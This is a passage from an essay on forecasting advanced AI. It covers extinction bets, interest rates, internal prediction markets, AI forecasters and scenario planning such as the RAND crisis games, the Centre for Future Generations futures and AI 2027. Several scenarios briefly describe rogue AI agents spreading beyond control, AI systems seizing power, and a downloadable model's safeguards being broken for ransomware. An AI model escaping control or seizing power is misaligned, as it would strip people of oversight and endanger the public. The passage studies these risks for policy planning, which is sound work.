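where p is his probability of the disaster and r is the real interest rate at which he could otherwise borrow. If r is 2%, an ordinary loan would cost him $129 in 2030, so the bet makes sense only if he puts the chance above 35%. If r is 5%, the loan would cost $189 and any probability above 6% is enough. An outsider who doesn't know his borrowing costs therefore learns little from the bet about how worried he is.

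The bet also requires Caplan to trust that Yudkowsky will pay 13 years later. That is reasonable for $100 between two public figures. A lender would demand collateral for $100,000 from a stranger, and a borrower who has to set aside $200,000 in assets cannot spend the money before the world ends. Such bets are therefore likely to stay small and scattered. The outcome will also be weak evidence, because Caplan wins if the world still exists in 2030, and it probably would even if the risk had been 30%.

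### Interest rates as a forecast

The bond market prices loans on a much larger scale. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would already be high. A person who expects to die has little reason to save, and neither does a person who expects to become very rich. Lenders would therefore demand more interest in both cases. A standard equation in economics expresses this as

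r = ρ + δ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption and θ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 1.5%, r is 2.5%. A 3% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 5.5%, and growth of 10% a year without that danger would raise it to 11%.

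*AGI and the EMH* (2023) concluded from low long-term real interest rates that markets did not expect either aligned or unaligned transformative AI within 30 years. The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect public information. A follow-up paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, also found that higher expected growth tends to go with higher long-term real rates.

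An investor who thinks bond prices understate the risk of disaster can profit before it happens, which no extinction contract allows. She can bet against a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end. If other investors come to share her fears and the real yield rises from 2% to 4%, the bond's price falls by 44%.

But interest rates are hard to interpret because they combine hopes and fears. A rise of three percentage points could mean a 3% yearly chance of extinction or three points of extra growth. Rates also respond to government borrowing and central bank policy. The theory assumes that savers will share in the growth, but workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down just as AI became powerful. And if only a small group of investors expects transformative AI, they may not have enough money to move global bond markets.

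Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examines changes in American bond yields, rather than their level, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on government and corporate bonds typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance less likely.

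The fall is the opposite of what a simple reading of the theory would suggest, since better models should make transformative AI seem closer. Investors may have expected even more from each release. There were also only a handful of releases, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. Analysts therefore cannot safely take the fall as evidence that investors are unworried about AI.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

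If no event will settle a question in time, an organiser can score forecasters against other people's forecasts. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad and colleagues proposed this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Two groups work separately on the same question, and each forecaster's score depends on how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to weigh the evidence carefully, her best strategy is to do the same.

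They tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes, and both groups did better than forecasters with no such incentive. In a second study, separate teams gave similar estimates of how policies against COVID-19 would change the number of deaths, although nobody could check whether the estimates were correct.

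The method is less convincing for extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Under a squared-error rule, the penalty for a gap that large is only 0.0007 points, so neither group has much incentive to find out why their estimates differ by a factor of about eight. An organiser could score the ratio of the two estimates instead.

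Two groups can also agree and both be wrong. The same tournament's superforecasters and experts both gave AI less than a 10% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Their forecasts had an error of only 0.004 when scored against each other, but errors of 0.95 and 0.84, respectively, when scored against the actual outcome.

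## Forecasting inside companies and governments

Public exchanges never list many of the questions that matter most to an organisation. In the earlier example, hardly anyone outside the AI laboratory knows whether its safety tests are on schedule, but dozens of its employees do. Companies have tried to collect this kind of knowledge with internal markets since at least 1990, when Robin Hanson built one for 18 people at Project Xanadu, a hypertext start-up. Intelligence agencies have also run markets and forecasting contests. The forecasts have mostly been fairly accurate, but few managers or officials have kept using them.

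### Google, Ford and Koch

Google opened an internal market called Prophit in April 2005. A few employees had built it in the fifth of their working time that the company let them spend on their own projects. Anyone at Google could bet artificial money on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time or reaching a certain number of Gmail users. Each quarter Google raffled off $10,000 in prizes, and successful traders got more tickets. About a third of the questions were for fun, such as one on the quality of a new Star Wars film, which the organisers included to attract people to the serious ones.

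*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) compared Prophit with markets at Ford and at Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and building materials. Cowgill had helped create Prophit, so he was not a neutral judge. Ford asked staff in marketing, engineering and design to forecast weekly car sales and to guess which new features focus groups would like. Koch invited 58 employees to bet on outside events that affected its business, such as the price of spandex in China, and 57 took part.

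| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Average squared error, compared with in-house forecasts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

The in-house forecasts were most serious at Ford, which had long employed experts to predict sales because it ordered parts based on their predictions. Google and Koch had no expert forecasters for these questions, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the estimates of whoever had helped write the contracts. For a question about Gmail, for example, the product manager divided the possible numbers of users into five ranges that she thought equally likely, and the midpoint of the middle range served as her forecast. The comparison at Ford is therefore the hardest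 test, but it covers only 78 forecasts. If the market and the experts were equally good, a gap as large as the one observed would still appear about one time in ten.

Ford's experts also knew things that the traders did not. The combination of market and expert forecasts that best matched actual sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the experts a weight of 0.38. A company in Ford's position would do better to average the two forecasts than to rely on the market alone.

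### Employees' optimism

Google's traders were too hopeful, above all about deadlines. In 38 markets on whether a project would finish on time, the researchers' estimates imply that a share in the on-time outcome paid out, on average, roughly

price − 0.24 − 0.25 × (price − 0.50).

Over two and a half years, projects that traders gave a 75% chance of meeting their deadlines met them only about 45% of the time on average. This optimistic bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period, as experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful ones stopped trading. A company that opens a new market should expect the early prices on its own deadlines to be much too high.

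Some of this optimism came from people close to the work. Members of a project's team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades, tended to bet on success, and didn't profit from their inside position. Experienced engineers at headquarters who were not on the project bet the other way and earned more. Mood also affected prices. A 2% rise in Google's share price raised the prices of hopeful outcomes by 3 or 4 cents the next day, but the effect then vanished, so it probably had little to do with new information about the projects. An earlier paper, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that employees who sat within a few feet of one another traded alike, so the 1,465 traders held far fewer independent opinions than their number suggests.

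Ford's markets on car features did worst. Traders overpriced almost every feature that traded below 70 cents, and features with lukewarm staff support hardly ever satisfied a focus group. Betting on success always meant buying, so the researchers could not separate optimism from a preference for buying. That may be why Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, the published version of the study, single out only Google for optimism. Ford announced in 2011 that it had dropped an in-car vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier because of the trading. Because prices were generally too high, rejecting an unpopular feature was probably safe, but approving one at 60 cents would not have been.

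### What managers did with bad news

Prophit's best-known success concerned a senior executive post on a new project, which Google had failed to fill for six quarters in a row. Traders put the chance of filling it very low. An executive joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Managers then changed their plans for the team and the kind of candidate they wanted, and filled the post that quarter.

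Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers closed or restricted an internal market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects, which the researchers could not name, became a public debacle. They suggest several motives. An executive may prefer that nobody measure a project's prospects until customers have judged it. Managers may already know about the problem, so the market only spreads the news and discourages staff. At a publicly traded company, a price that reveals an imminent failure may also be inside information, which would oblige the company to restrict its employees' share dealing or tell investors early. Google left its advertising revenue out of Prophit for that reason.

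When the economist Alex Tabarrok linked to the study and wrote that corporate prediction markets work well, Hanson replied in the comments that the companies had discontinued them (Information Transfer Economics, 2015). Google's market, Prophit, closed for reasons other than inaccuracy. According to Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, the team had always meant to open it to the public, and in March 2010 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft asked the CFTC to legalise such markets. After the financial crisis, however, regulators were no longer keen on new kinds of contract. The team gradually left, and the last markets paid out in 2011. Cowgill later regretted that they had treated the internal market as a step towards a public one instead of as a product.

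Schwarz learned how hard it was to persuade managers to support a prediction market when he worked at Waymo, the self-driving car company. Waymo's teams disagreed about which projects would do most to prevent collisions, so he built a small market in which engineers forecast the company's safety measurements. A vice-president said that the forecasts would help divisions share those measurements, but that his own division aimed to restrict them. No manager supported the project, and Schwarz moved back to Google.

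In April 2020 Schwarz opened a second market at Google, called Gleangen. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees had used it, roughly ten times as many as had used Prophit. Several times it gave high odds to a pandemic policy long before Google adopted it. When Schwarz offered Gleangen to the people who forecast demand for data centres, accuracy was not their main concern, although a forecast that was too high could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Hundreds of people used those forecasts, and managers earned credit for making the forecasting process transparent and easy to adjust. The process also settled which parts of Google would get scarce computing power, and a more accurate forecast from outside the process might have upset those bargains.

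In 2022 Schwarz ran a contest on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Participants forecast when Google would add such a model to Gmail and how large Google's next model would be. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Schwarz realised that executives would have wanted forecasts about OpenAI and Microsoft. He concluded that a company should start with questions about its competitors, because the answers won't embarrass anyone inside the company.

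### A market on safety milestones

Anthropic has also built an internal market. According to Schwarz, engineer Keri Warr announced it at a 2024 conference and said it would have a "focus on decision-makers". Kubinec, relaying The Information, wrote at the end of 2025 that Google and Anthropic staff could bet play money on when a team would finish a project. Neither account gives results. An attendee's sparse notes from the same conference (kb.iter.ca, 2024) list internal prediction markets beside Anthropic's safety levels, along with a worry that too much of a game can distract people from important work.

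Suppose an AI company plans to finish testing its next model for dangerous abilities by 1 December, and staff report in every update that the work is on schedule, but the internal market on that deadline trades at 35 cents. If the company's staff are as optimistic as Google's were in the early years, the real chance is nearer 15% by the formula above. Managers would learn that the people doing the tests do not believe the schedule, which no engineer may have wanted to tell her boss. They would still have to find out why, since the tests might need more machines or the model might be failing them.

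A contract on the release date alone could do harm, because a team can meet a deadline by testing less thoroughly. Managers could also ask whether outside testers will find a serious fault within three months of release, for example. If the chance of meeting the deadline and the chance of a later fault rose in the same week, managers would have reason to suspect the team was cutting back on testing.

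A laboratory would have good reasons to be cautious. After an accident, a lawyer or regulator could use a price of 35 cents as evidence that the company had known its tests were behind. An employee could also use that price to bet real money on a late launch on Polymarket. Using play money inside the company would at least give engineers little reason to delay the tests to win a bet. Secrecy would also limit the number of traders, but Koch's markets had only 57 and were the best calibrated of the three. Koch and Ford both used software with Hanson's automated market maker, which suits a group that small.

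### The Policy Analysis Market

Governments that set up prediction markets have had to worry about public opinion as well as embarrassed managers. In 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding the Policy Analysis Market, an exchange for futures on political events in the Middle East. Its designers planned for about 10,000 traders, who would be able to bet on the prospects of individual countries and combine several events in one contract.

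On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the project at a press conference. Its website showed sample screens in faint print behind the text, and a contractor had filled small parts of two of them with examples that included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Wyden called the plan "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon answered that markets often beat expert opinion, but cancelled the project within a day. John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA unit responsible, offered his resignation the same week.

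The senators objected mainly on moral grounds, that a government should not invite people to profit from murder. There was also a practical worry that someone planning an attack could bet on it first. The stakes were small, so the winnings would hardly have been a reason to commit an attack, but a plotter could also have bet against one to make it look less likely. The case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, the soldier whom prosecutors accuse of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, suggests that people with secret knowledge of violence will trade on it if they can. The Policy Analysis Market was cancelled over a list of examples on its website before it opened, so nobody knows whether its prices would have helped analysts.

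### Forecasting contests for intelligence analysts

Later government projects mostly did not involve betting money. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in which university teams gave daily probabilities on hundreds of questions about world affairs. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the other teams so clearly that IARPA dropped them after two years. According to Tetlock, its forecasts beat those of a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The project gave people short training in probability and put them in teams. It grouped the best performers together, and they became the first superforecasters.

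The tournament also compared a prediction market, in which some participants traded, with probabilities stated by other participants. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the average was more accurate than the market when researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result away from 50%. Stated probabilities are therefore useful for an organisation with few potential traders, because twenty people can provide them on a question that would attract too little trading to produce a sensible price.

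In 2020 the British government opened a similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar, for its own officials. Within about a year, some 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. Also in 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened a public site, Foretell, with questions on AI research, investment and the supply of computer chips. It later became INFER, under the University of Maryland, and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND also runs scenario exercises on AI, which are a separate method.

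Participation figures are much easier to find than examples of officials changing a decision because of one of these forecasts, though analysts may have used the forecasts in work that remains secret. In his audit for Asterisk, Schwarz judged that some of the experiments by the CIA, the wider American intelligence services and British analysts went better than others, but all were small.

### Good forecasts that nobody uses

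Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on health, technology and global risks over more than ten years. Schwarz, who used to work there, says they have had minimal effect on institutions. Its forecasts of one event conditional on another, which economists had long requested, have had no more effect.

Individuals do use the site. In February 2020, a Metaculus question about a new coronavirus led Schwarz to cancel a trip that would have left him stranded. He needed nobody's permission, but a hospital manager who read the same forecast would have had to persuade a finance director to buy masks because strangers on the internet thought a pandemic was likely, and then explain the expense if no pandemic came. Nobody would have blamed her for ignoring the forecast, as nearly everyone did.

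Schwarz thinks the main problem is distribution. Energy traders and shipping companies see Polymarket's prices because journalists quote them, and few journalists quote Metaculus. That is probably part of the answer, but it does not explain why Google's data-centre managers did not act on forecasts they had seen and mostly agreed would improve accuracy. They lacked a reason to act on a more accurate forecast. An organisation could give managers one by deciding in advance what action a forecast will trigger, so that a manager who follows it is carrying out a plan and does not have to defend a hunch.

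### AI systems as forecasters

Companies now sell AI systems that research a question and return a probability. Most consist of an ordinary large language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a program that guides it through a long search. In 2024, Google researchers found that an earlier model did better than chance but much worse than Gleangen's traders, though the gap had narrowed two years later.

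Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* places various forecasters on one scale, based on comparisons that Metaculus makes.

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% to everything | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best ordinary AI model | 20 |
| Crowd forecast | 25 |
| Best specialised AI system | 30 |
| Professional forecasters | 35 |
| Best forecasting team, in good conditions | 40 to 50 |
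| Perfect foresight | 100 |

These figures are rough. The blog's author guessed some of them with help from AI, and some of the data on specialised systems came from Schwarz, whose company sells one. Other evidence supports the general order. In a seasonal Metaculus contest of about 50 questions in 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. By the middle of the next contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that system had fallen to 40th, and only two of the ten leading humans from the spring were in the top ten again. With so few questions, a single contest cannot reliably rank skilled forecasters of similar ability. AI companies have released stronger models since then.

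The founder of one start-up said that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Even if he is right, his result may be unusual, because many people have built trading systems and those who lost money rarely present them at conferences. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing six leading models in advance and giving each $10,000 to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. On Polymarket, over a shorter period, they lost an average of about 1%.

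The experiment does not show that AI forecasts are bad. The models had little of the extra programming that specialised systems use, and they made trading decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, which can be expensive when each purchase costs more than the price at which the model could sell. All six also chose from the same 29 series of contracts on Kalshi, so their losses are not independent evidence. A forecaster can be nearly as accurate as the market and still lose money trading in it, because a trader has to be right where the price is wrong. That accuracy is enough for an organisation that only wants a reasonable probability.

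### What cheap forecasts change

Astral Codex Ten asked one of the commercial systems whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system read 212 sources in five minutes, charged $8 and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. No one can check these answers for years, and the two systems may rely on the same few language models, so they could easily agree and both be wrong. But the human would normally have taken weeks, and at $8 a forecast, organisations can afford to ask questions they would not pay a professional to study.

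This is most useful for questions that draw too few traders for an internal market to work well. A supplier of medical software might want to follow 50 questions about regulators, rivals and the AI models it buys, most of them too dull to attract bets. Forecasting each one every week at $8 would cost $20,800 a year, about half of what Google spent annually on Prophit's prizes. The company would not need to find traders or subsidize a thin market. It could check the system's accuracy by keeping a Brier score on the questions that settle within a few months.

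An AI system that reads only public sources cannot take into account that the laboratory's engineers no longer believe their schedule. The company could give it the internal status reports, but those present the project as on track. Managers still need the engineers' own estimates for such questions, and could collect them through a short anonymous survey if a market seems too public. AI forecasts can therefore replace outside crowds sooner than internal crowds.

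Further gains in accuracy may matter less than they seem to. Astral Codex Ten estimates that if a market of skilled forecasters gave a 50% chance to an event that then happened, an AI system far better than any today might have given it 54% to 62%. By the same rough conversion, the gap between the best AI systems and professional forecasters is one or two percentage points on such a question. Astral Codex Ten expects organisations to gain much more by consulting any competent forecast than by replacing a good one with a better one.

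He also found out how hard that is. He supports a campaign for a treaty under which the United States and China would slow down AI and verify compliance by monitoring data centres. When he asked the two commercial systems how likely such a treaty was, their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was too unusual for them and kept his view. He had some grounds, since specialists have beaten superforecasters on AI before, but a manager whose project has just received a 1% forecast could make the same argument.

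## Scenario exercises on advanced AI

In scenario analysis, planners test their plans against several detailed futures. It is meant for questions such as what a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI would have to contain, or what a foreign ministry should do if a serious accident made other governments want one within a month. Forecasts of 1% and 2% for such a treaty do not answer these questions.

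### How planners choose their futures

Kyosovska and Crichton Miller (2026) describe the usual steps in a scenario exercise. Planners study the present to find the forces that could change it most, then combine them into several possible futures. They also choose the outcome they want and work backwards to the policies that could produce it in each future, a step known as backcasting. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a research institute, took 21 experts and stakeholders through this process to consider how AI might affect innovation and jobs in Europe by 2045.

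The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how British officials developed a set of AI scenarios in 2023. They picked five uncertainties that they judged both important and hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative, and the officials wrote a story for each.

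The 2026 edition also has five stories. In the mildest, AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected. In the most extreme, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task, and developers neglect safety as they race one another. None of the stories includes action by the UK government, so a department can add its own policy to each one and ask whether the policy would still work.

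### Five futures for Europe

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think-tank that advises European policymakers, used the same technique with more variables in *Advanced AI* (2025). According to the centre, the team began with 25 factors and kept nine that could change major decisions and did not simply follow from one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because they would depend largely on how well AI could work on its own. The British officials, however, made job losses a separate uncertainty in 2026, because companies can use AI widely without dismissing many people.

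The team turned each of the nine factors into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, the answer on automated AI research is yes if AI makes the whole process of AI research and development at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers.

The team then discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It dropped futures in which the United States and China race for dominance even though AI cannot yet automate AI research, because it thought governments would have too little reason to race. It also dropped futures in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it thought plausible but less useful to policymakers.

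The centre describes four rules of this kind. Applied strictly, they would leave 210 combinations, which the team then grouped into about ten stories. Most of the narrowing therefore depended on the team's judgement of which futures were alike and which mattered. Even a formal rule can exclude an important future by accident. One rule excludes any future in which there is no treaty, one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, and the American lead over China is less than a year. Read literally, it excludes a future in which a Chinese laboratory is a year ahead of everyone, because the United States would then have no lead.

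Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in war, but the comments led it to add a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff. Some of the experts worked at RAND or on the scenario *AI 2027*, so similarities between these projects are only weak evidence that they are right.

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures, each with two endings. The futures differ mainly in whether AI rapidly accelerates its own development and whether one dominant developer or several competitors control the most advanced systems.

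| Future | What happens | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows as good training data runs out | Cheap, useful AI spreads calmly, or criminals use downloadable models for mass hacking |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | A European rival competes successfully, or the companies can threaten to leave Europe |
| Diplomacy | Safety incidents frighten governments into cooperating | A few licensed companies provide safe AI, or trust breaks down during a pause |
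| Arms Race | The United States and China compete for a decisive advantage | An uneasy balance, or a war that begins with an invasion of Taiwan |
| Take-off | AI automates its own development | Great wealth with little human control, or AI systems seize power |

The two endings of Plateau depend on whether a new AI model succeeds. In 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI trains the model with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. If the model disappoints, investors lose interest and people keep using the AI they already have. If it succeeds, a competitor soon releases a similar model that anyone can download. That December, a group of researchers breaks the downloadable model's safeguards, and ransomware attacks overwhelm retailers and local governments. The head of a city's computer department can learn from this that a technical breakthrough may be worse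 for her than a failure, and that she should watch for the release of downloadable models.

### Testing policies against the five futures

The team later used the stories to choose policies. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* began with more than 40 proposals, which evaluators rated for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in each future. Each evaluator also gave an overall confidence level and voted for ten favourites. The centre kept the 20 proposals that did well in all five futures and flagged any for which at least three evaluators saw serious risks in particular futures.

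One of the 20 is a unified European capital market, which would make it easier for AI companies to raise money. The evaluators judged this critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where those with the most capital win, and essential in Take-off, where Europe would need to raise money quickly. In Diplomacy it would give European negotiators more to offer. In Plateau it would help pay for the wider use of existing AI, though the need would be less urgent.

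Looking for proposals that work in every scenario protects Europe against planning for the wrong future, but it also favours proposals that were already popular for other reasons. For example, the centre supports unified capital markets by citing an earlier report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. A reader who already agreed with Draghi might not change her mind about anything.

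The test also ignores how likely the futures are, and this can affect which policy is best. Suppose that training more cyber-defence staff would be worth €3 billion to Europe in every future. Subsidising downloadable models would be worth €6 billion in four of the futures but would cost €4 billion in Take-off, where attackers would misuse them. Someone looking for robust policies would choose the training. But the subsidy is worth more on average if the chance of Take-off is below 30%, since at 30% both are worth €3 billion (6 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = 3). An official might still choose the training to avoid the worst case, but she should know how much value she is giving up on average.

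### RAND's crisis games

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 players act out a crisis for two hours, with no preparation needed. They usually play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Girven, one of the researchers, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play summed across players. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* gives a total in the hundreds.

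*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four sessions of a game about a huge cyberattack. In the first turn, the players had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were spreading through computer networks around the world, for unknown reasons.

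The players favoured incompatible responses to attacks by China, terrorists and a rogue AI, so they wanted above all a quick way to identify the attacker. They also wanted the government to be able to analyse unfamiliar AI systems quickly, although many noted that most people with the skills to do so worked for private companies. They asked for secure communications, backup systems for water and power, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. Many thought that if the attacker was a rogue AI, it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the crisis had begun.

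*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a different crisis exercise. The players first learned that China was planning to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have achieved it already and wanted direct government support.

In this exercise, the players disagreed about what AGI was, and therefore about how long the government had to act. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American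 lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

The definition of AGI matters because it affects how long the president has to act. If AGI means a system that can do most valuable work, businesses may take years to adopt it, and the president has time to consult Congress. If it means a system that will quickly improve itself far beyond human ability, a delay of a few weeks could be decisive. The company's claim to have crossed a threshold fits either definition, so a president who acted on the word "AGI" alone might choose the wrong response.

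RAND has since used the method in other settings. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 officials, analysts and specialists faced a simulated pandemic after the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped create. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

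Running one scenario several times with different people makes it less likely that a single talkative player determined the findings, but every group still faces the crisis the researchers wrote. If every session of Robot Insurgency includes an attack that the government cannot attribute, many players will say attribution matters. Some RAND researchers had also argued for contingency plans before they published these results, so their finding that players wanted more plans is less surprising than it would be from a sceptical team. The exercises are better evidence of what officials don't know how to do than of which dangers deserve the most money.

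### Planning without agreeing on the odds

Sessions like these fit the broader argument of Sarma and colleagues (RAND, 2026) that planners should treat forecasts of AGI as tools for building scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a Chinese attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter greatly and takes years to prepare for. On this view, an official who reads that AGI may arrive in the early 2030s should ask what her department would need in that case, which matters more than whether the chance is 20% or 40%.

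Their report sorts policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Some are worth having whenever it arrives, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems. Others make sense only if it arrives soon, such as strict emergency rules, or only if it arrives late, such as waiting to help displaced workers. Officials should state which date these policies assume and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

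The evidence that triggers a policy should suit that policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in testing, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous before any company sells it. Help for workers can respond to falling wages or rising unemployment, but the government would still have to set up retraining schemes and unemployment insurance beforehand, because new programmes take years to legislate.

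Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for abandoning the assumption that AGI is far away: AI systems independently completing software projects of several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both need more precise wording, as an event contract would. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that the best models in February 2026 could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time. At an 80% success rate, METR's record that April was 1.5 hours. Going from 1.5 to 12 hours takes three doublings, or 21 months at the average rate of progress since 2019, so the choice of success rate could move the trigger by well over a year. The second trigger depends on information that AI companies hold and may not want to publish.

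The comparison with Taiwan also has limits. Military planners can count ships and know roughly what an invasion would involve. Even they need some sense of the odds to decide how much of the defence budget to spend on each contingency. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that an appeal to possible catastrophe can justify almost any precaution, and that badly designed rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors. They propose starting with measures that would be useful in many futures. This is sensible, but a department that has already hired its AI experts still has to decide whether to spend its next £10 million on AGI or on floods.

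### AI 2027, a single story with dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and become far more capable than people within about three years. It has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and AI takes over, and another in which people slow down and keep control. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), published by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, described *AI 2027* as a forecast and announced a second scenario that would recommend what the American government should do.

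The organisation uses stories to find weaknesses in policies. Anyone proposing a policy has to write a plausible account of how it would make the world better, and many proposals for AGI run into difficulties there. For example, "laboratories should pause after a serious accident" sounds reasonable, but to write the story, the author has to decide who judges whether the accident was serious, whether Chinese laboratories stop too, and who allows everyone to start again.

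Because the story has dates, people can check it. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the predicted speed, while most of its descriptive claims had held up. At that speed, an event set two years ahead in the story would take three years. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo has moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Authors who grade themselves have some freedom to choose which claims to count, but readers who disagree can grade the original text themselves.

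A long scenario is very unlikely to come true in every detail. If it has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of happening. A single right or wrong step is not enough to confirm or refute the general forecast behind the scenario.

### How vivid stories distort probabilities

Adding details to a story makes it less probable but often more convincing. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event requires an invasion as well as a suspension, so it cannot be more likely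 than the first. Yet the second group's average estimate was about 0.47%, against 0.14% for the first group. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Readers of AI scenarios could easily make the same mistake. A reader might give a 5% chance to a wave of AI hacking that causes billions of dollars of damage. After reading about FrontierAI, its competitor and the researchers who broke the safeguards, she might give a 10% chance to such a wave starting in exactly that way.

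Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a related problem among specialists. Experts in his experiments estimated the chances of several possible futures, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and worked through how each might come about. The more ways they imagined, the more likely each future seemed, until their probabilities added up to more than one. Specialists who were most willing to consider different ideas, usually the better forecasters, inflated their estimates most.

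Suppose an official reads the five European futures and then gives Plateau 25%, Big AI 30%, Arms Race 30%, Diplomacy 20% and Take-off 25%, a total of 130%. If she traded at those prices, she would pay $1.30 for a set of five "yes" shares of which only one could pay $1. Dividing each number by 1.3 would bring the total to 100%, but it would not correct any bias toward the story she found most gripping. The real future may combine elements of several British scenarios, so their probabilities need not add up to 100% and this rescaling would not be valid.

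### Whether scenario planning improves decisions

Few studies have tested whether people who use scenarios make better decisions. Paul Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, found that people who had worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which usually helps because most people's ranges are too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, found in an experiment that scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a problem was worded and improved the quality of their decisions. These results may not carry over to people who have to defend a budget or live with the consequences of their decisions.

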